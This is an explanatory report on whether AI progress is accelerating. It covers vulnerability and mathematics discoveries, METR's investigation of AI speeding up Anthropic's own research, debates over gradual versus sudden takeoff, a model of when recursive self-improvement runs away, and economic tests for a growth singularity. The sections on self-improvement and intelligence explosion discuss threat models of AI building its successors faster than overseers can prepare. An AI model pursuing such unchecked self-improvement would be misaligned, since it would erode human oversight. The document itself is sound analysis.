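AI's help with its own development is a poor explanation for a change in 2024, because the best models early that year had time horizons of only a few minutes. It could matter more now. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on Anthropic's internal index but roughly on trend by outside estimates of its ECI score. Todd considered AI's help as an explanation but thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely.

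### Have discoveries accelerated too?

If AI has become much more capable, people using it should be making discoveries faster. In METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush used public records of discoveries in cyber security, mathematics and algorithms to check whether the pace changed around January 2026. AI agents gathered and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that some mistakes probably remain.

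The clearest acceleration is in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit:

| Software | Vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 | Disclosed in 2026, up to June or August | Of these, linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 26 |

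The increase includes serious flaws, although Cunningham and Rush found that more severe categories generally grew less. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview.

Companies have also spent heavily on searching for flaws, so the counts reflect effort as well as ability. In the first half of 2026, disclosures of new flaws rose by 45% over the previous six months, while newly recorded cases of attackers exploiting a flaw rose by 10%. That gap may still narrow, because exploitation can come months or years after disclosure.

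Mathematics has probably accelerated, but this is harder to measure. Monthly combinatorics submissions to arXiv, an online archive of research papers, almost doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743. But more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in theorems, figures or tables per arXiv paper, and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022.

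Cunningham and Rush therefore also checked well-known lists of unsolved problems. Mathematicians had used AI to settle two of the problems and half of a third in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which they disproved. The lists are short and solutions are rare, so this is weak evidence of a faster rate. The Riemann hypothesis is on three of the lists, and the proof released in November would add a far more famous problem to those settled.

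Progress in algorithms has not clearly sped up. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running efforts to make computation more efficient, including a chess engine and a contest to train a small language model quickly. The chess engine, Stockfish, has kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and none of the gains came from AI. AI has contributed five improvements to the language-model contest, but they account for a fairly small share of the total progress. In a contest to train an image-recognition program quickly, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, which is not an unusually large improvement for that contest.

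Cunningham and Rush find this puzzling because a research team reported in January that a simple AI method had beaten the best known result on every optimisation problem the team tried. The finding that puzzles them also fits poorly with the idea that AI speeds up progress wherever a computer can check the answer, since a program's speed is very easy to check.

They suggest that people may have spent less on these problems than on finding vulnerabilities, or that the problems may be harder for language models. AI companies have a commercial reason to keep better training methods secret. If they are, algorithms could be improving faster inside those companies than the public records show.

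## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Nobody has shown the stronger claim that an intelligence explosion is happening, in which each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner.

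The strong singularity claim depends on this loop because the loop would remove a long-standing limit on technological progress, the number of people able to do research. If AI systems did the research, every improvement in AI would also enlarge the research workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years.

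Nobody claims yet to have an AI that can build its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote their own code, then they copied snippets from chatbots, and now they delegate hours of work to agents. The last stage, in which Claude builds and trains its successors, is dated "20XX".

### Gradual or sudden takeoff?

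People who expect machines to improve themselves disagree about how much warning there will be. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this in a long series of blog posts in 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools and tells investors that it will soon overtake the rest of the economy. They also discussed a real candidate, Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team used the computer tools it was building to build better ones. The team was decades ahead of its time in some respects, but it did not gain an ever-growing lead over everyone else.

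In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson describes a "local" intelligence explosion. A small team with very few resources finds a big innovation in the design of its AI system. The improved system helps the team find more innovations, and soon they outperform the rest of the world. Hanson thinks this is unlikely because progress usually comes from many small innovations made in many places, so a single team has little chance of pulling so far ahead.

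Yudkowsky thinks the history of ordinary tools is a poor guide, because Engelbart's tools did not make his team any more intelligent. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses some of its thinking to build a better mind. He has compared the process to a nuclear pile. If each splitting atom sets off slightly less than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off slightly more than one, the reaction grows without further help. The pile can cross that line without any dramatic change, so the people watching it may get little warning.

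Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, replies that people will build AI that is fairly good at improving AI before they build AI that is extremely good at it. He expects competing companies to use the fairly good version straight away, so the world will already be changing quickly when the extremely good version arrives. In 2018 he made the testable prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be faster than any past growth in world output.

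The evidence from 2026 fits Christiano's account of the early stage. Several companies already use AI agents that cannot do research on their own but help people do it faster. Anthropic, with its thousands of expensive chips, is also nothing like the tiny team Hanson described. But a gradual start does not rule out Yudkowsky's threshold, since a nuclear pile also warms up a little before it goes critical.

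### When does the loop run away?

Suppose the number of computer chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Software capability is the amount of useful AI work those chips can do, so doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The threshold is r = 1, above which each doubling of software capability takes less time than the last.

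The reason is a race between a growing workforce and harder problems. Each doubling of software doubles the workforce. It also uses up the easier discoveries, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in the time needed:

time for next doubling ÷ time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is 1.11, the next doubling needs about 1.87 times as much research. Twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 0.93 times as long as the last one. If r is 0.91, the next doubling needs about 2.14 times as much research and takes 1.07 times as long. Starting from a first doubling of 12 months, the results are as follows:

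| | r = 1.11 | r = 1 | r = 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Eleventh doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time for the first 10 doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for the first 20 doublings | 11.2 years | 20 years | 41.8 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 15 years | never | never |

The left-hand column shows hyperbolic growth, which reaches a mathematical singularity after about 15 years. The middle column shows exponential growth. In the right-hand column, the growth rate declines, although capability keeps rising.

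A runaway loop can still take years to produce large gains. With r at 1.11, capability takes more than seven years to rise a thousandfold. A fading loop can also produce large gains, since capability rises a thousandfold in 14 years with r at 0.91. The "fast takeoff" of days or months that some people expect would require an r well above 1, or a first doubling much shorter than a year.

The real r would also fall as researchers approached the limits of what their chips can do, so even a true runaway would eventually end. And companies are buying more chips, which can keep AI improving quickly whether or not the software loop sustains itself.

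As long as people do most of the research, the feedback loop is weaker than this calculation implies. If AI contributes a tenth of the research effort, doubling the AI workforce raises the total by only 10%. Crossing the threshold therefore takes both a high enough r and AI that can replace human researchers rather than just assist them. According to METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tom Cunningham et al., 2026) models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the effect could be strong enough to sustain itself.

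### How well can anyone measure r?

Estimates of r need a measure of how fast software has improved. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

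Suppose, for illustration, that total research effort doubled once a year during that period. If software doubled every 8 months, r would be 1.5, which is enough for a runaway. At the slow end of the interval, 14 months, r would be 0.86 and the loop would fade. At the fast end, it would be 2.4. The uncertainty about software alone therefore covers both outcomes, and research effort is even harder to measure.

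The real uncertainty may be much larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some doubtful statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. It also questions what the estimates measure, since most software progress may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that work better with more computation.

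This last possibility would weaken the case for a software-only explosion. If past gains depended on building ever larger models, even a large number of AI researchers could not simply repeat them with a fixed number of chips. Estimates of r based on past software progress would then be too high.

### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

Any part of the work that AI cannot speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, nine for tasks that AI can accelerate and one for an experiment that has to run on a computer. If AI does the tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, a 5.3-fold speed-up. If AI does them a hundred times as fast, the speed-up is 9.2-fold. Even if AI does them instantly, the experiment still takes a week, so the project speeds up at most tenfold.

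Many parts of AI research could belong to the tenth that is hard to speed up. Researchers have to wait for experiments, agree on what to try next and find out whether a method that worked on a small model also works on a large one. They can sometimes get around a bottleneck by changing how they work, for instance by running smaller experiments or choosing them more carefully. The tenfold limit applies only if they keep working in the same way.

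Companies' own figures mostly cover the parts of AI development that AI speeds up. Before February 2025, Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The Decoder reports that by June 2026 the company's leaders put its share at over 90%, if scripts and experimental code are included. Each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality.

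The figure may still be informative. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, finds that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher (Kwa 2026). He presents this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

His argument implies that a bottleneck would limit how much more code a researcher could produce. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and that work has to grow in step with the code, then even instant coding could only double the output of both, because the researcher would have only twice as much time for the other work. An eightfold increase in code would be impossible. So either the bottleneck is looser than that or much of the extra code doesn't contribute to useful research, as online replies to Kwa suggested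 it might not. Programmers who can get code with little effort will ask for code they would never have bothered to write.

Staff surveys produce larger numbers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output, and the median answer was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally happy if its technical employees had no AI help but worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. The author considers this very unlikely. Even if output had risen fourfold, his best guess is that AI progress would speed up only about 1.75 times.

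A simple bottleneck calculation, which is not Redwood's own model, reproduces this guess if 57% of the work speeds up fourfold and the other 43% stays the same. If the 57% sped up twelvefold, overall progress would speed up only 2.1 times. Under these assumptions, people could report that AI had tripled their productivity since the fourfold speedup, while the company's progress would be only about 20% faster.

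Self-reports are also unreliable. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median reported change in the value of their work was a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to doubt even those figures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the whole loop comes from an investigation that METR carried out at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR's researchers data that outsiders normally never see. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, which reprints parts of METR's report, this included:

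- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- figures on training compute and on the efficiency of training methods
- internal surveys, and data on the amount of code written and the money spent running AI agents
- about 15 interviews with key staff

Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this acceleration also often met METR's team. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

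METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

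METR is confident that Anthropic did not achieve this by increasing its training compute faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR roughly estimates that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If so, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the growth rate, and other causes about 0.2. METR is very uncertain about the 80% figure and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

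AI mostly helps Anthropic's researchers rather than replacing them. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work had contributed less than AI assistance, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default increase further.

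The 1.9 figure depends on the date chosen for a bend in the trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier analysis by Anthropic that shows how sensitive such figures can be. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, the index's growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, released a few months later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The later date left almost no data after the bend except Mythos Preview's unusually high score.

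METR had more data because it included several unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them under the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration figure of 1.7 before METR added the newest models. The newsletter thezvi argues that the released models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out.

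That strengthens the case for acceleration, but it also means that outsiders cannot test the models that strengthen it. The public ECI, which includes every developer's released models, showed no second acceleration by September. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic's best internal models may be well ahead of any the public index has scored, and other developers may not have sped up as much.

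Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls on the company's Slack. Users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company.

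In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report to argue that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey hardly supported it, because the sample was small, the answer options were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before automating all of it, which is what METR went on to report in November.

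### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say when they depended on removed evidence. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to fit it together.

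McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is reasonable, but also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its safety policy.

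Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read both the public and private versions of the report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration."

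METR's conclusion still deserves considerable weight. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access to their models. Its researchers are also less likely to have talked themselves into the conclusion, because they did not expect it. They thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, since discoveries get harder and progress depends on growing compute, but most of those who worked on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence.

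METR says its estimate could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. METR says the estimate could also be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

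### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but thinks this feedback loop is much too weak to produce runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, but without a sudden explosion.

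A simple feedback calculation illustrates the size of this shortfall. The loop has a strength of 1 when each improvement leads to another of equal size. If it must become 5 to 10 times stronger to reach that point, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2. A 10% improvement would then lead to a further 1–2%, followed by ever smaller gains. The total would be between 11.1% and 12.5%, so AI's improvement of itself would add little to the original gain.

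Naam argues mostly from diminishing returns. He says large gains on benchmarks or in lines of code lead to smaller gains in real research, which is harder than the tests. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which he reads as flat, as evidence that the feedback loop is weak. He also says the remaining ideas are harder to find, so keeping up even the present rate of progress takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may therefore be needed just to maintain the pace.

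This last point explains how AI could be very useful to researchers without any visible acceleration. If each year the problems become twice as hard and AI doubles what researchers can do, progress continues at the old rate. People inside the company would truthfully report that AI had transformed their work, even though the trend line stayed straight.

METR's findings count against one part of this case. Naam wrote in September that he saw no signs of acceleration, though he said that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. METR has since found a sign of it at Anthropic. Whatever AI contributed there seems to have more than offset the harder problems, at least for a year.

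Naam's main claim, about the strength of the loop, is harder to refute. METR estimated how much all the AI built so far is helping, whereas the strength of the loop is how much extra help each further improvement brings. Even if the loop is weak, the total can grow large over years if growing investment in chips and people also keeps improving AI. Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

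### Does a doubled pace mean a runaway?

Two hypothetical laboratories each take twelve months to build a new generation of AI, then use it to build the next one in six months, with an equal gain in capability. In the first laboratory, the help from AI stops growing, so every later generation also takes six months. In the second, each generation halves the time again, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Eighteen months after the start, both have doubled their pace and their records are identical. The runaway in the second laboratory becomes visible only with the next generation, which takes three months instead of six.

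Anthropic is in a similar position. METR compared the average growth rate before October 2025 with the rate since, which can show that the pace rose but not that it will keep rising. A one-off doubling of the growth rate would be a trend break followed by ordinary exponential growth. It would still be serious, because regulators and safety researchers would have half as long to prepare for each new level of capability.

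In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings by its own models. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi, extrapolates from that data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. But a rise from less than 1% to 26% is little evidence of how soon Claude could lead the last few per cent. By the bottleneck calculation, if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole cannot go more than ten times as fast.

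Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion in AI progress, because r could still be below 1. In that case, progress would slow after an initial burst, as the AI systems doing the research ran into increasingly hard problems. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI system that can advance deep learning research by March 2028, but meeting that target would not by itself produce an explosion.

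The case for a runaway would be much stronger if each gain of the same size took less time than the last while compute kept growing at the same rate. METR saw no evidence that bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

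## Does the economy show a break in its growth?

The American economy does not yet show a break in growth that anyone can trace to AI. AI companies' sales are multiplying, and spending on data centres is now large enough to affect national output. Productivity has picked up only modestly, and nobody knows how much of that comes from AI. The main disagreement is over whether these figures mean AI's effects are small or just delayed.

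### What an economic singularity would require

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus describes the singularity as a boundary after which growth rises sharply because ever-faster improvements spread through the economy. As a practical test, he puts the boundary at growth of 20% a year. Even the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists is well below that, at about 9% a year.

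Cheap computing is not enough to cause such growth. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, and growth did not take off. Nordhaus argues that production also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect of better computers depends on how easily they can replace those inputs.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose machines become 10% cheaper relative to workers. If the elasticity is 1.25, firms buy so many more machines per worker that their spending on machines rises by about 3% relative to wages. If it is 0.5, they buy only a few more, and relative spending on machines falls by about 5%. So if machines keep getting cheaper, they eventually account for most spending as long as the elasticity stays above 1. If it stays below 1, their share of spending shrinks toward zero, and the inputs that are not improving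 limit growth.

In the first case, growth leads to more growth. Suppose machines do all the work, and $100 worth of machines produces $50 of output a year, of which the owners reinvest $10. The stock of machines then grows by 10% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, the owners can reinvest $20 and the stock grows by 20%. After another doubling, it grows by 40%.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and information technology that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Labour's share of income fell towards zero, yet wages were growing by 200% a year by year 80, because workers received a tiny share of an enormous output. But output stays finite at every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

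He also considered whether consumers could produce rapid growth by shifting their spending towards the goods that improve fastest. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, the share spent on goods whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The model implies several things that should be visible in national statistics before a singularity arrives. Nordhaus checked them against American data that ended in 2014 or 2015:

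| Test | Why the theory predicts it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Otherwise improving machines become a smaller part of the economy | Ambiguous: it is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | The same inputs should yield more output at an increasing rate | Failed: growth peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Owners of machines receive income that used to go to workers | Passed: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
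| Capital is growing faster than output, at an accelerating rate | Improving machines pile up ever faster | Failed: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information technology is a rising share of all capital | It should eventually crowd out every other kind | Passed, but the rise was slow |
| Productivity is accelerating in industries that use information technology | If statistics miss the improvement in computers, it should show up among their users | Failed: there was no broad acceleration |

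Nordhaus extended the two trends that passed his tests to the level at which growth takes off in his simulation. Capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information technology's share would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

The passed tests are weaker evidence than they look, since some of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement problems. The estimate of a century is shaky because it assumes that the two shares keep rising at a steady pace, while in the theory the process accelerates. The data also end seven years before ChatGPT, so they show only that earlier computers had not started the process.

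Nachtrieb (2026) finds in *Equations of Motion for an Economy* that electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper without making it more productive per dollar. If new capital became 1% more productive each year, economic growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical life of capital, and the official data would show an upward bend. Seventy-five years of American records contain no such bend. Nachtrieb thinks AI could be the first technology to produce one, but finding out could take another 13 years of large-scale use.

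Growth in total output looks just as ordinary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds that this century, American growth has exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the country recovered from the pandemic. Kurzweil himself acknowledged a "productivity puzzle" in his 2024 book.

A newer model, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), suggests that Nordhaus's first test may be unnecessary. In the model, firms accumulate data as they produce, and the data make their machines better at each task. Tasks may still depend on one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant. But a machine can fully replace a worker within a single task, and with enough data this substitution outweighs the dependence between tasks. Output then becomes infinite in finite time, even if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last. An elasticity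 near 1 in today's statistics would therefore not rule out a later explosion.

### Growth over thousands of years

Nordhaus's tests cover less than 150 years. Growth has accelerated enormously over a much longer period, and some researchers think that makes another acceleration likely.

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides economic history into periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. It fits this pattern to 54 estimates of world output going back two million years. In its preferred version, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. If the next change speeds up growth by as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every one to two weeks. Doubling every two weeks would make it about 67 million times larger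 in a year.

This forecast is based on very few transitions, and it is sensitive to how the periods are joined. Hanson's simpler version, which just adds exponential curves, gives a next doubling time from under three weeks to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the simpler version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

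The preferred version has also matched later growth poorly. It implies growth of about 5% a year in the first two decades of this century, rising later to 11%. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of less than 4% a year.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a single accelerating curve instead. His data start with world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and end with $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. In his model, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. This is hyperbolic growth, the same kind that led to von Foerster's doomsday prediction. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, then ran the model forward 10,000 times. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a range of 16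 years either way.

He takes the result as a sign that the long-run economy is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite output. It also suggests to him that some neglected factor, such as natural resources or the time it takes to adopt inventions, will become important. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the explosion turned into a collapse.

His model also fails one of his own checks. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and measured how surprising the next figure was. Output was surprisingly high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and all four figures since 1990 were surprisingly low. The industrial revolution therefore looks like a real break, and recent growth has been slower than the model predicted.

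Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that any one-variable model can describe ten thousand years of varied history. Roodman replied that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, but that this would not make another episode less likely. He also admitted that elaborate mathematics may add little because the data are so bad.

Hanson's and Roodman's fits to economic output are not independent of von Foerster's fit to population. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so historians estimate earlier output largely from population, and for most of history the output curve has the same shape as the population curve.

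### Why growth left the hyperbola

The fall in birth rates best explains the slowdown, and it is also why von Foerster's forecast failed. For most of history, new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, dates the end of this loop to about 1880, when people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they became wealthier.

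Output per person in those countries has since grown by about 2% a year, without accelerating. The number of researchers has risen exponentially over the last 80 years, but ideas have become harder to find, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Growth in world output stayed strong for longer because poorer countries were catching up.

Davidson argues that AI could restore the feedback loop. If AI systems can replace people in production and research, more output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas, and the population doesn't have to grow. To show how strong such a loop could be, Roodman imagines an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4.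 The economy can then invest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input and raises it from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such models depend on a "knife edge". If returns to adding more inputs diminish even slightly, growth eventually settles down, and if they increase, output grows ever faster toward infinity. The modeler's choice of one number therefore largely determines the answer. This is a fair reason not to trust the dates these models give. But only steady exponential growth requires that number to be exactly right, unless something outside the model keeps growth steady. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, technology does this by improving at a constant rate that the model does not explain.

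Davidson concludes that growth above 30% a year by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he thinks stagnation is highly plausible too. His argument depends on AI replacing people almost completely. A few essential tasks that only humans can do might be enough to prevent such growth.

### Sales, investment and jobs

AI companies are growing at the sort of pace the theory describes. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that it was near $70 billion. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source quoted by Reuters. If these reports are right, the two companies' annualised sales equal about 0.4% of American output. This figure overstates their direct contribution, because some customers are abroad and the companies spend much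 of the money on inputs from other firms.

Investment is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase alone equals about 1% of American output, though buying imported chips or building data centres abroad does not itself add to that output. A construction boom raises output while it lasts, whether or not the finished data centres make anyone more productive.

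Adoption is rising more slowly. The share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures published in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in about five years. The share includes both firms that use AI occasionally and firms that have rebuilt their business around it.

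American productivity growth had been 1% to 1.5% a year for more than fifteen years before it rose above 2% in 2024. It probably stayed above 2% for most of 2025, but that is too short a period to establish a lasting break in the trend. Firms were also still benefiting from earlier investments in cloud and mobile computing, so AI does not explain all of the increase.

The clearest sign in employment concerns young people. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. Both can be true because young people in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. Employers may be replacing the simplest work first, or hiring fewer beginners because they expect AI to do that work soon.

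### Invention, application and diffusion

Some observers expected the delay. In March 2023 the economist Paul Krugman pointed out that electrification and computing had taken decades to have a notable economic effect, as Fortune (2023) reported. The delay with computers had puzzled economists. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) quotes Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

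*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, offers an explanation. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from diffusion, the slow process in which people and organisations adopt the applications and change how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure invention. The economy changes through diffusion, which is limited by how quickly firms, professions and regulators adapt. When factories first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned whole factories around electric power.

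AI has increased output at some stages of software development more than at others. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The rest of the work is a bottleneck, as it is in AI research. Someone still has to persuade people to use the software, and users have no more time than before.

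Soon after ChatGPT's release, Daniel Lemire made a similar forecast in Communications of the ACM that can now be checked. He offered one public bet that mainstream economists would see no mass unemployment caused by AI by the end of 2024, and another that AI would barely have changed measures of productivity by then. He reasoned that if technology were wiping out jobs, output per worker would jump first, and it had not.

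He would have won the first bet easily and probably the second. Productivity growth did improve in 2024, but AI use was too limited to explain much of the improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Lemire's longer forecast was that a measurable effect on the whole economy would take "many years". Almost four years after ChatGPT, this still looks right for productivity but less so for investment, where the effect is already large.

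### Could the change be late and then fast?

AI has some advantages over electricity. It reaches customers through devices and internet connections they already have, and ChatGPT could not have spread so quickly without them. A developer can also improve a model for every user on the same day. But the low share of working hours that involved AI in 2024 shows why user counts can mislead. A hospital's staff can each open an account in a minute, but the hospital may still need years to reorganise its work around AI.

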